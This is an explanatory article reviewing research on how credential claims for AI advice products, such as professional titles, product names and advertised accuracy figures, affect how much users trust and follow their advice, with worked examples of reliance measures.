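# How claims about a product's credentials shape how much users rely on AI advice

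## What is a credential claim, and how is reliance on AI advice measured?

A credential claim is any statement, name or sign that indicates to users that an AI product has a certain skill, qualification, accuracy or approval. AI products now give advice on law, medicine, money and other matters that people used to take to a professional. Many companies describe these products in the language of the professions, or quote accuracy figures and exam results for them. A disclaimer often appears nearby, limiting the promises made about the product or warning that its output may be wrong.

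OpenAI offers a product called ChatGPT Health, which a reviewer tried out in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Health told me I'm pregnant (I'm not)*, yet the company's terms of use require users to agree not to rely on the output as "a substitute for professional advice". Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* quotes another clause, which forbids using the service for tailored legal or medical advice unless a licensed professional takes part. Brenda Leong, who directs the AI division of the law firm ZwillGen, told the outlet that OpenAI meant to shift as much responsibility as it could to the user. A lawsuit covered in CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence.

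A person with a worrying symptom therefore has a product whose name suggests health care but whose contract rules it out as a replacement for a doctor. Experiments can test how much weight that person gives the product's answer, and describing them requires a few terms.

### Kinds of credential claim

Credential claims differ in how easy they are to check. A role title gives the product a human occupation, as in DoNotPay's "robot lawyer". The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) later brought a case against the company. A product name, such as "ChatGPT Health" or America.gov, can suggest expertise or authority without asserting anything. America.gov is the US government chatbot that Gounder tested with 37 questions in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*.

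Accuracy figures and exam results look more like evidence. For example, an advertisement might call a skin-checking app "95% accurate" or say that a legal assistant "passed the bar exam". Either claim could be true and still mislead, because the test may have little in common with what customers ask. Licences and certificates come from an outside body (a badge might read "certified for clinical use"), while endorsements come from members of the profession ("recommended by 500 nurses").

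Some credential claims come from the chatbot during a conversation rather than from advertising. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, reports that AI characters on five websites produced false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers when the news organisation Spotlight PA prompted them.

Credentials give people a good reason to trust professionals they have never met. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people come to depend on machines, gives the example of engineers, whom people trust because of the education and regulation behind the role, without knowing anything about their individual ability. A title on an AI product invites the same inference, often with no comparable schooling, licensing board or disciplinary process behind it.

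### Trust, reliance and calibration

Lee and See define trust as a person's attitude that someone or something will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. For AI advice, trust is how competent and reliable the user believes the system is. Reliance is a behaviour, the extent to which the user's decision follows the system's advice.

Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, describe a customer who does not trust the bank's adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. Someone who generally trusts an adviser can also reject a particular piece of advice. Lee and See add practical obstacles to reliance, such as having no time to switch the machine on or finding that using it takes more effort than it saves.

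Studies have found a gap between how much people say they trust an AI and how much they follow its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's scores on a trust questionnaire correlated with their tendency to follow the AI's recommendation at r = 0.425, which leaves about 82% of the variation in following unexplained. In *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) point to earlier experiments in which stated trust and behaviour differed so clearly that one team wrote of a "trust reliance paradox". Raees and Papangelis (2026) conclude from a review of 22 studies, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, that trust ratings do not necessarily reveal whether people rely on AI when they should. An experiment in which an AI's title raises trust ratings therefore does not show whether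 people would act differently.

Trust calibration is the match between how much a user trusts a system and how reliable it is. Lee and See draw it as a graph, with the system's capability on the horizontal axis and the user's trust on the vertical. The two match along the diagonal, while points above it represent overtrust and points below it distrust. They also consider how sharply trust responds to differences in capability (resolution) and whether it attaches to a particular function or moment or to the system as a whole (specificity). Specificity matters a lot for chatbots, because the same chatbot may summarise a lease well but invent a filing deadline. Calling the product a lawyer is a claim about the whole system, so at best it sets the right general level of trust without helping users decide which answers to doubt.

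Badly matched trust can lead to what Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call misuse and disuse of automation. Misuse is over-reliance, and disuse is neglect or underuse, which they trace mostly to false alarms. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and which drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers and undermined their potential benefits.

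Over-reliance means following advice that is no better than the user's own judgement, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that would have improved the decision. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is better than one's own judgement and rejecting it when it is not. A claim that makes people follow the system more often, whether or not its advice is good, will reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance, so a study that measures only one will miss the effect on the other.

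### Measures of reliance

To measure reliance, researchers need to know what the user would have done without the advice. Most use the judge–advisor system, a set-up from research on human advice in which the participant answers alone, sees the advice, and answers again. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used steps like these.

When the answers are numbers, the usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the user's first estimate to the advice that the user moves:

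weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a user guesses that an insurance claim is worth $4,000, a chatbot puts it at $6,000, and the user settles on $4,600. The user has moved $600 of the $2,000 toward the chatbot's estimate, so the weight of advice is 600 / 2,000, or 0.3. A user who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it fully scores 1. Love and colleagues give 0.3 as the typical average in such studies, but they warn that different behavior can produce the same average. A participant who keeps the first estimate seven times out of ten and fully adopts the advice the other three times also averages 0.3.

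The measure can produce extreme values when the advice is close to the first estimate, because the denominator is then very small. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, a 400-person experiment on warnings and similar interventions, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) mention an estimate that changed from 600 to 4,480 after advice of 544. This gives a weight of −69.3, and they excluded such values from the analysis.

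Studies using weight of advice give some early evidence that an adviser's description affects how much people rely on the advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Of the factors tested, only this description independently predicted the overall weight. The meta-analysis covers advice from both people and algorithms, so it doesn't show how much a title affects reliance on an AI product in particular. Whether 48% is appropriate depends on the adviser's accuracy. Moving about halfway is sensible if the adviser is as accurate as the user and their errors are independent, but it is too much if the adviser only sounds like an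 expert.

With multiple-choice questions, researchers can't measure how far someone's answer moves toward the AI's, so they count how often people switch to it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that counting simple agreement would lump together people who followed the AI and people who already thought the same. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define reliance as the probability that the user chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from the user's own answer.

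Bo and colleagues go on to sort the disagreements by whether the advice would have improved the user's answer. This yields two rates and a ratio:

- relative reliance on the AI (RLR) = helpful advice followed / all helpful advice
- relative self-reliance (RSR) = unhelpful advice rejected / all unhelpful advice
- appropriate reliance ratio = RLR / (1 − RSR)

Since 1 − RSR is the share of unhelpful advice the user follows, the ratio compares how often the user follows helpful and unhelpful advice. A ratio of 1 means the user follows both at the same rate and shows no ability to tell them apart. A ratio above 1 means the user follows helpful advice more often than unhelpful advice.

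The two rates originate with Schemmer and colleagues, who count advice as unhelpful only when it is wrong and the user's first answer was right. Bo and colleagues also include cases where the user and the AI give different wrong answers to a multiple-choice question, reasoning that the user gains nothing by switching. Figures from the two papers are therefore not strictly comparable.

An experiment by Schemmer and colleagues shows why both rates are necessary. About 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI system. Participants who saw the advice without explanations rejected it 72% of the time when it was wrong and their own first answer was right. Schemmer and colleagues take this as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But when the advice was right and their first answer was wrong, the same group followed it only 30% of the time, close to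 the 28% rate at which they had followed wrong advice. This looks more like a general reluctance to follow advice than an ability to tell good advice from bad.

Researchers have not agreed on a single way to measure reliance. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies that compare the final decision with the correctness of the advice, ten that use Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and two that assess whether the technology's influence on the user was beneficial or harmful. When the user and the AI make the same mistake and the user sticks to it, the first, older approach counts this as over-reliance, while Schemmer and colleagues exclude the case. Participants in 20 of the 22 studies were novices, so the results are weak evidence of how practising doctors or lawyers would respond.

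A more awkward problem for research on consumer products is that the rates require a first answer from the user. Bo and colleagues defend asking for one because it gets participants to engage with the task, and because studies that show the advice straight away can produce artificially high over-reliance. Yet people often turn to a legal or medical chatbot because they have no answer of their own. Experiments with two rounds of answers may understate how much such people rely on the advice.

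### A worked example

In an invented example, a user receives 100 pieces of advice, each of which conflicts with the user's own first answer. Half would improve the decision and half would make it worse. The user follows 30 of the 50 helpful pieces and 20 of the 50 unhelpful ones, so RLR is 0.6, RSR is 0.6 and the ratio is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. After the company adds a credential claim, the user follows 40 of the helpful pieces and 30 of the unhelpful ones. RLR rises to 0.8, RSR falls to 0.4, and the ratio drops to 0.8 / 0.6 = 1.33. The table repeats the calculation for a better product, with 80 helpful and 20 unhelpful pieces and the same rates of following.

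| Product | Credential claim | Helpful advice followed | Unhelpful advice followed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 helpful, 50 unhelpful | no | 30 | 20 | 1.5 |
| 50 helpful, 50 unhelpful | yes | 40 | 30 | 1.33 |
| 80 helpful, 20 unhelpful | no | 48 | 8 | 1.5 |
| 80 helpful, 20 unhelpful | yes | 64 | 12 | 1.33 |

The harm of a credential claim depends on how good the product is. The claim adds 10 good decisions and 10 bad ones with the weaker product, and 16 good and 4 bad with the better one. The ratio falls by the same amount in both cases because it measures how well the user tells helpful advice from unhelpful advice, regardless of how much of the advice is helpful. If only 20 pieces of advice were helpful and 80 were unhelpful, the same claim would add 4 good decisions and 16 bad ones.

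Whether the claim does harm also depends on the stakes. Guo and colleagues argue for measuring reliance by what is gained or lost, since a count treats every error alike. In the 80–20 case, the claim still does harm on balance if the loss from a bad decision is more than four times the gain from a good one. A missed court deadline or an untreated infection could easily be that harmful. The researchers' framework also distinguishes between losses from following the AI too often or too rarely overall and losses from following it on the wrong occasions. In the example, the claim raises both rates of following by 20 percentage points, so the user follows the AI more often but gets no better at picking the right occasions.

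A product's advertised accuracy does not show how often its advice is helpful when it disagrees with a user, because that also depends on the user's own accuracy. Suppose a product answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and makes its errors independently of the user's. If the user gets 85% right alone, about 61% of the conflicting advice is helpful. If the user gets 60% right alone, about 86% is. Now suppose a credential claim makes both users 20 percentage points more likely to follow conflicting advice, whether it is helpful or harmful. For every 100 disagreements, the more knowledgeable user would switch to the right answer about 12 more times and to the wrong one about 8 more times. For the novice, the figures would be about 17 and 3.

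## Do titles such as "expert" or "lawyer" make people rely more on a machine?

The worked example was based on the assumption that a credential claim makes users follow a product's advice more often. Researchers have tested versions of this assumption since the early 1990s, first with television sets and luggage scanners and more recently with chatbots. Labels often change how people rate advice, but there is less evidence that they change what people do. The clearest effects come from labels that name a human expert rather than an expert machine.

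### A label on a television set

In an experiment that Nass, Reeves and Leshner published in 1996, every participant rated the same news and entertainment segments, and only the signs on the televisions differed. One group saw everything on a "news and entertainment television". The other saw the news on a "news television" and the entertainment on an "entertainment television". Reeves and Nass report in their book *The Media Equation* that the second group found the news more informative and objective and the entertainment more relaxing and enjoyable. An early account from the Stanford University News Service in 1992 attributed this to a social norm of seeing generalists as less competent than specialists.

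A television doesn't make the programmes it shows, so the sign gave viewers no reason to expect better news. In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) call the result a "premature cognitive commitment", meaning roughly that viewers accepted the label on sight and didn't question it later.

Koh and Sundar later tested the "specialist" label on something closer to an adviser, a software agent that helped people shop for wine online. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Processing of Specialist Versus Generalist Sources in Online Media* (2010), 140 shoppers trusted a "specialist" agent more than a generalist one, and the label also increased their trust in the website and the product descriptions. A companion experiment with 124 people, *Effects of specialization in computers, web sites, and web agents* (2010), labelled the agent, the site and the computer separately and found effects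 on trust and on how long people took to decide. Neither trust nor decision time measures whether shoppers bought the wine the agent recommended.

### Expert and novice machines

Automation researchers use the word "pedigree" for the expertise an adviser is said to have before the user has seen it perform. In *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability* (Madhavan, 2005), participants screened airline luggage with advice from a machine or a human. The experimenters introduced the adviser as a novice or an expert. In the version Madhavan and Wiegmann published in 2007, the advisers were right 90% or 70% of the time, so participants could compare the description with the performance.

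Participants relied more on "novice" machines than on "novice" humans, but this advantage did not hold for "experts". When "expert" machines made errors, reliance on them fell significantly relative to reliance on "expert" humans. The 2007 paper reports this effect for advisers who were right 70% of the time. Participants' stated trust, however, stayed higher for machines than for humans throughout.

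A plausible explanation is that people expect an expert machine to be nearly perfect, so a visible mistake contradicts their expectations more than a human expert's mistake would. If this is also true of AI products, an "expert" title could increase reliance only until the user notices a mistake. A luggage screener has many chances to notice one. Someone who asks a chatbot about a court deadline may learn of the error months later or not at all, and the title would keep increasing their reliance in the meantime.

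Other experiments used a military planning game in which participants pick the safest route for a convoy through a hostile city. A map of past bomb sites and enemy territory favours one route, while a human intelligence officer recommends another in a 30-second video. In *Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids*, Pearson, Welk and colleagues (2016) ran the game with 126 students without varying the expertise of either adviser. They found no significant difference between how often students followed the map and how often they followed the officer.

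*Who's the real expert here?* (Pearson, Geden and Mayhorn, 2019) used a similar task and varied the descriptions of both advisers. Participants generally trusted the human more, even when the machine was described much like an expert. They trusted the machine more only when its pedigree was far greater than the human's. Unlike in the luggage study, trust strongly predicted which adviser people relied on.

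The luggage screeners leaned towards the machine at the novice level, while the convoy planners leaned towards the human. The tasks may explain the difference, since spotting a weapon in an X-ray image looks like a job for a machine and judging enemy activity seems to call for human experience. The convoy task also forced participants to choose between two advisers who openly disagreed. Their position was closer to that of a patient whose doctor and chatbot disagree than to that of someone who consults only a chatbot.

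### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

A larger body of research shows the same disagreement, with experimenters repeatedly finding both algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to give less weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from a human, even when the algorithm performs better. Algorithm appreciation is the tendency to give advice more weight when it seems to come from an algorithm.

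Hou and Jung (2021), in *Who is the Expert?*, noticed that studies that found aversion to algorithms tended to compare the algorithm with a physician, a financial expert or "a very well qualified person", while studies that found appreciation tended to compare it with another participant or an average of other participants. There are exceptions, such as a study that found aversion to an autonomous driving program when the alternative was simply "a human driver". Still, the pattern suggests that people might be responding more to the expertise in the description than to whether the adviser is a machine.

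Hou and Jung tested this by running the same experiment twice with different descriptions. Participants answered questions with a number from 0 to 100, such as how long a line was or how many people out of 100 would find one painting more creative than another. They then saw a suggestion and answered again. The suggestion was always the participant's own first answer plus or minus 6 to 9 points, no matter who had supposedly made it. Hou and Jung measured the weight of advice, which they called the "influence factor".

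In the first experiment, the human adviser was another worker from the online platform, and the algorithm was an AI with a grand name, such as "Galaxy II Artificial Intelligence System". Both had supposedly outscored most participants in an earlier study. The AI's suggestions moved people 57% of the way toward the suggested answer, compared with 45% for the human's. In the second experiment, the human advice came from a group of experts with years of experience in art education and creativity, and the algorithm was an aggregate of ordinary workers' answers. This time the experts' suggestions moved people 58% of the way, compared with 45% for the algorithm's.

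Ratings of the advisers' expertise followed the same pattern. On a scale from 3 to 21, participants rated the AI 15.4 and the human 12.4 in the first experiment, and the human experts 16.6 and the algorithm 13.2 in the second. Once Hou and Jung controlled for these ratings, whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm no longer made a significant difference. However, participants gave the ratings after they had taken or ignored the advice, so some may have based their ratings on their own behaviour.

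The art experts' influence did not depend on whether the question was about art. If anything, their lead over the algorithm was clearer on analytical questions, such as the length of a line, although this difference between question types did not hold up in a more robust test. People may not check closely whether a credential fits the question, which matters for products that have one title but answer questions on any subject.

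The samples are a serious weakness of these experiments. Hou and Jung recruited 120 people for each but kept only 47 in the first and 36 in the second. Many of the others had failed an attention check or changed their answers wildly. Hou and Jung had registered both exclusion rules in advance, but the second removed people for the behaviour the study measured. The suggestions also weren't designed to be right or wrong, so the experiments measured how much people relied on advice, not whether they relied on it appropriately.

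Larger reviews also find that perceived competence matters. MIT Sloan describes a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies, with over 80,000 participants, which found that people tend to favour AI when they consider it more capable than humans and the task doesn't require personalisation. Otherwise they tend to be averse to it. Legal and medical advice usually depends on personal circumstances, so a title that raises perceived capability may meet only one of these two conditions. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI (0.21 standard deviations), which varied with the domain and with how researchers labelled the AI.

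### A nurse, an "AI nurse" and ChatGPT

*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) comes close to testing whether the title "AI nurse" sets a product apart from a general chatbot. In a preregistered experiment, 1,502 US adults each read conversations in which a fictional person asked for health advice. The adviser was a licensed human nurse, an "AI nurse" custom-trained on medical data, or ChatGPT, which the experimenters described as not purpose-built for clinical use.

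On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the credibility of the human nurse's advice at 3.53, the AI nurse's at 3.13 and ChatGPT's at 3.21. The difference between the two AI systems was not statistically significant. The AI nurse did no better on perceived competence, scoring 4.82 out of 7 against 4.88 for ChatGPT and 5.6 for the human nurse. Landrum and colleagues suggest that people may already see ChatGPT as broadly competent, and that its familiarity helped it against an unknown product. Each participant also saw only one adviser, which makes a subtle difference in description harder to notice.

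The experimenters also varied whether the advice matched common expectations. For a person with chest discomfort, for example, the intuitive advice was to seek emergency care, and the counterintuitive advice was to treat acid reflux because the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. Both versions were accurate. Participants rated the intuitive advice 0.34 points more credible, about the same as the gap between the human nurse and the machines. They also rated whether the person should take the advice, on a scale from 1 to 4. Intuitiveness made a difference of 0.28 points there, and the human nurse scored 0.16 points higher than the AI nurse.

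The source label therefore affected decisions about whether to act less than the content did, but it affected credibility about equally. The experiment probably overstates the label's importance, because Landrum and colleagues removed anyone who could not correctly name the source, and users of real products may pay less attention. The counterintuitive advice was correct, so the main error in this experiment was discounting good advice, and the "AI nurse" label did not reduce that error.

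People who were more sceptical of conventional medicine rated the AI nurse as more competent (r = 0.18), but ratings of ChatGPT showed no such pattern. The correlation is weak and the analysis was exploratory, so this is only tentative evidence that a medical title on a machine might appeal most to people already inclined to avoid doctors.

### Sounding like an expert

A chatbot can also write like a professional without any title. In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) tested writing style and labels separately with 285 US adults and eight financial decisions, such as paying off credit card debt or buying travel insurance. They wrote each piece of advice in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and an online community, with the same facts and recommendation in all three. Some participants saw the matching label, some saw none and some saw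 a wrong one.

Compared with no label, an expert label raised the perceived knowledge of the source by 0.225 standard deviations and participants' stated willingness to follow the advice by 0.21. Its effect on trust was not statistically significant. An "online community" label raised stated willingness by almost as much, 0.19, so much of the expert label's apparent benefit may come from having any named source.

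Style affected more of the ratings. Participants found expert-style advice clearer and better suited to the situation than AI-style advice, by 0.33 standard deviations on a combined measure, and saw less risk of harm in it. When they ranked the three styles, 47% put the expert style first, and the share was almost the same among people who saw no labels. Only 7% said the displayed source had influenced their ranking, although people are often poor judges of what influences them.

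A second paper on the same experiment, *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), estimates the effect of expert style on stated willingness to follow the advice at 0.23 standard deviations, hardly more than the label's 0.21. Style's advantage is therefore that it affects a wider range of ratings. In the case most like false advertising, where AI-style text carried an expert label, ratings of overall quality and of fit with the situation were each 0.47 standard deviations higher than for the same text without a label. Ratings of expert-style text changed little with the label. Kapadia and colleagues treat this comparison as descriptive, and all their participants judged advice to a fictional person and risked no money of their own.

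The expert label also attributed the advice to a human planner, so it shows what might happen if a company passed off a machine's advice as a professional's. That is a stronger claim than "AI financial planner". The results for style suggest that a company could drop the title and keep some of the advantage by training the chatbot to write like a planner.

Readers' beliefs about who wrote a piece of advice can matter even when it carries no label. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed psychologists and psychotherapists judged psychological advice without knowing who had written it. They could not tell AI advice from experts' advice, yet 93.55% preferred the advice they believed an expert had written, whether or not one had. This figure overstates the effect of a label, because the clinicians formed these beliefs themselves, and some probably credited advice to an expert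 because they already liked it.

### What people do when the label changes

Few experiments have given a chatbot a professional or official identity and then recorded what people did with its answers. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) comes close. In that study, ASHAs (community health workers in India) decided whether to accept correct and incorrect answers from chatbots with different social identities, including a fellow health worker and the health department.

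Over-reliance was high even on the clearer questions, where the workers accepted more than half of the incorrect answers overall. The fellow-worker version did about as well as the baseline chatbot, and workers accepted 57.1% of its wrong answers. Workers judged the health-department version's answers more accurately. Participants said its unfamiliar interface made them pause and compare the advice with their own knowledge. An official identity thus made these workers more careful, the opposite of what one would expect from a warning about credentials. But they had training to check the advice against, which patients and tenants usually lack.

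In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) also found that a chatbot's stated origin made little difference. They asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund increased correct choices by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund reduced them by almost 30. The chatbot's influence was just as strong when they presented it as a bank's and disclosed the bank's interest. The bank's name might add authority while the disclosure reduces it, so the experiment can't show that either had no effect alone. It does show how strongly a chatbot with no professional title can influence people's choices.

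In two comparisons of AI and human advisers, people's ratings of the advice did not match how they used it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of personalised AI advice, cites one in which radiologists rated identical advice lower when it was labelled as coming from AI. The label changed neither their accuracy nor their reliance on the advice.

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had people discuss a donation with a chatbot or another person before deciding how much to give. Participants judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the humans, but donations did not differ between the two groups, or from those of people who had received no advice. Because participants did not seem to rely on the advice from either source, the study provides little evidence about how titles affect reliance on questions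 where people want an answer.

### "Autopilot"

A product name can also change what people believe is safe. Tesla called its driver-assistance system "Autopilot", though drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel and watch the road. Teoh (2020), of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, asked more than 2,000 US drivers what they thought was safe with five systems, identifying each system by name but not by make of car. Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. No more than 33% thought so for any other system, including Cadillac's "Super Cruise", which did allow hands-free driving on some roads.

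Teoh measured only beliefs, and people who are actually driving also have alerts and experience to guide them. Still, a gap of at least 15 percentage points from a name alone is large, and the belief was about a specific dangerous act rather than a general impression of quality.

In December 2025 the California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's use of the name "Autopilot" was misleading, and threatened a 30-day suspension of the company's licence to sell cars in the state. Tesla stopped using the name in its California marketing, and in February 2026 the department announced that it would not suspend the licence.

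### How large are the effects?

The studies differ most in whether they recorded decisions or opinions. The table sets out the ones that bear most directly on titles.

| Study | Label | What people did or reported | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madhavan | "expert" or "novice", machine or human | decisions in luggage screening | "expert" machines lost more reliance after errors |
| Pearson and colleagues (2019) | level of expertise, machine and human | choice of route, trust ratings | human preferred unless the machine's pedigree was far greater |
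| Hou and Jung | descriptions of both advisers | change in estimates | 12 to 13 points of weight of advice |
| *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* | health department or fellow worker | acceptance of right and wrong answers | official version improved discernment |
| Landrum and colleagues | "AI nurse" or ChatGPT | ratings | no significant difference |
| Kapadia and colleagues | human financial planner or none | ratings and stated intentions | 0.21 standard deviations on intended reliance |

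Hou and Jung's result is the most useful for judging the size of the effect, because it measures behaviour on a scale that other studies share. Its 12-point difference is close to the gap between high-quality and neutral descriptions in Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis. For the user in the earlier example, whose estimate of an insurance claim was $2,000 below the chatbot's, it would move the final figure by about $240. That is a modest change to one estimate, but a company with millions of users would produce it many times. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to see a doctor, the same effect would change the outcome only for people who were already close to undecided.

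Even this estimate may be too high for a title on a chatbot. Hou and Jung changed the descriptions of both advisers at once, and participants met the human and the algorithm in turn, which invites comparison. In the closest test of a professional title on a machine, the "AI nurse" had no advantage over ChatGPT, although the test recorded only opinions. None of these experiments labeled a chatbot an "AI lawyer" and counted how often people followed its wrong answers.

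## Do accuracy figures, exam results and certificates change reliance?

An accuracy figure is more specific than a title such as "AI lawyer", which implies no particular error rate. A product that is "98% accurate" should be wrong about once in 50 answers, and users can check this by counting its errors. Experimenters can therefore give people a figure, let them see how the system performs, and record how often they follow its advice before and after. Exam results and certificates are harder to test this way because they concern performance on other tasks or qualities other than accuracy.

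### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked 1,994 US crowdworkers to predict whether people at real speed-dating events would want to see their date again. Participants made each prediction, saw a machine-learning model's prediction and could then change their own. One group read nothing about the model's accuracy. The other groups each read that it had been right in 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large set of earlier cases, and saw their figure again with every prediction. The model's predictions were the same for everyone. After 20 of the 40 predictions, participants saw their own score so far and the model's, which was always 80%.

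Before seeing the scores, participants told that the model was 90% or 95% accurate generally switched to its answer more often than those told 60%, 70% or nothing. Those told 70% followed the model about as often as those given no figure, so a company would have gained little by advertising 70%. Stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often participants switched before they saw the scores, and a smaller but still statistically significant 1.4% afterward. A bonus of ten cents for each correct prediction made no detectable difference, although much higher stakes might.

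Two follow-up experiments varied how well the model did in the first half. In one, with 757 people, the model got either 55% or 100% right. People who had seen it score 55% no longer followed a model with a stated accuracy of 90% significantly more often than one with a stated accuracy of 60%, but people who had seen it score 100% still did. In the other, with 1,042 people, the stated figures were further apart, at 50% and 90%, and the higher one still increased switching after a score of 55%. A large enough exaggeration may therefore still increase reliance after people have seen the model do badly.

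Yin and colleagues also explored how individuals' trust in the model changed. People seemed to compare the model's score with their own and to trust the model more if it scored higher, unless it had fallen far short of its stated accuracy. An exaggerated figure might therefore prevent a system from gaining trust by outperforming its users. Reliance on the "expert" luggage-screening machines similarly fell more after errors.

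A later study showed more clearly that observed performance affects reliance more than stated accuracy does. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, gave the same task to 1,224 people, with a model whose stated accuracy was 60% or 90% and which got either 11 or 19 of the first 20 cases right. Once participants had seen the scores, the difference between 11 and 19 correct answers changed how often they switched to the model's answer by 0.75 standard deviations, while the difference between the two stated figures changed it by 0.19. A higher stated figure made people follow the model more often only if they had also seen it do well.

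Rechkemmer and Yin worry that people gave too much weight to only 20 cases. A model that gets 11 of 20 right could have a long-run accuracy anywhere from about 33% to 77%. The model in this study also gave a confidence score with each prediction. High scores made participants think a prediction was more likely to be correct, but did not reliably make them follow it.

The accuracy figures in the first speed-dating experiment were all true. Yin and colleagues built four models, which scored 60%, 70%, 90% and 95% on 500 cases, then used 40 other events on which all four made identical predictions. The four figures therefore described the same advice, and none matched the 80% accuracy that participants later saw. A company can also mislead customers with a true figure if its test cases differ from their questions.

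### How many cases is a claim worth?

One way to interpret these results is to treat a claim as a set of past cases that the user has not seen. Suppose a company advertises its product as 98% accurate, the figure at issue in one FTC case, and a user gives this as much weight as 50 past cases, 49 of them right. The user then checks 20 answers and finds that 11 are right. The combined record is 60 right out of 70, so the user still estimates the product's accuracy at 86%. Another user ignores the advertisement and starts with the equivalent of only two past cases, one right and one wrong. After the same 20 answers, this user's estimate is 12 out of 22, or 55%.

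In general, the calculation is:

estimate = (claimed accuracy × weight of the claim + checked answers that were right) / (weight of the claim + answers checked)

In Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment, a gap of 30 points in stated accuracy had about a quarter of the effect of a gap of 40 points in observed accuracy over 20 cases. If switching rises in proportion to the user's estimate of accuracy, the stated figure carried roughly as much weight as seven observed cases. The table shows what happens at each weight to a user who keeps finding that 55% of the answers are right.

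| Weight of the "98% accurate" claim | Before checking | After 20 checks | After 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ignored (one right, one wrong) | 50% | 55% | 55% |
| 7 cases | 98% | 66% | 58% |
| 50 cases | 98% | 86% | 69% |

Seven cases is probably too low a figure for ordinary use, because the experimenters did the marking and counting and showed the total on screen. Someone using a chatbot at home has to notice each mistake and remember it.

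Only answers that the user can check count towards the estimate. If the user can check one answer in five, 20 checks require 100 answers and 100 checks require 500. At that rate, a person who asks a legal chatbot two questions a month would need more than four years to make the first 20 checks. Claims about a product's credentials should therefore influence users longest where advice is hard to verify, as it often is in law and medicine.

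The averaging in this example is a simplification. A product that really was 98% accurate on this user's questions would get nine or more of 20 wrong less than once in ten billion times. A careful user would therefore conclude that the figure does not apply to these questions and ignore it instead of averaging it with experience. Some participants in Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment may have done roughly this. The stated figure mattered when the model had performed well but had little effect when it had performed badly, whereas simple averaging would give the figure the same influence in both cases.

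### When nobody marks the answers

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that feedback led people to follow accurate assistants more often and inaccurate ones less often. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, discussed five of them with an AI assistant, then answered those five again. Some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the consistently right assistant 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they followed the right assistant 38% of the time and the wrong one 48% of the time, and Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive.

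Nobody had told these participants that the assistant was accurate. Their reliance tended to be high from the start and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. A credential claim may therefore increase reliance less than a company might hope, because many users already think well of AI.

Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2022) compared the effects of an AI's stated and actual accuracy in *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces*. Participants judged whether photographs showed real or computer-generated faces, with an AI's verdict above each one. The AI was right either 60% or 90% of the time, and the screen listed its accuracy as either 60% or 90%, so half the participants read a false figure. Participants agreed with the 90% model 62.4% of the time when the screen listed its accuracy as 60%, and with the 60% model 59.6% of the time when the screen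 listed its accuracy as 90%. Boyd and colleagues conclude that people can recognise a model's performance whatever they have read about it.

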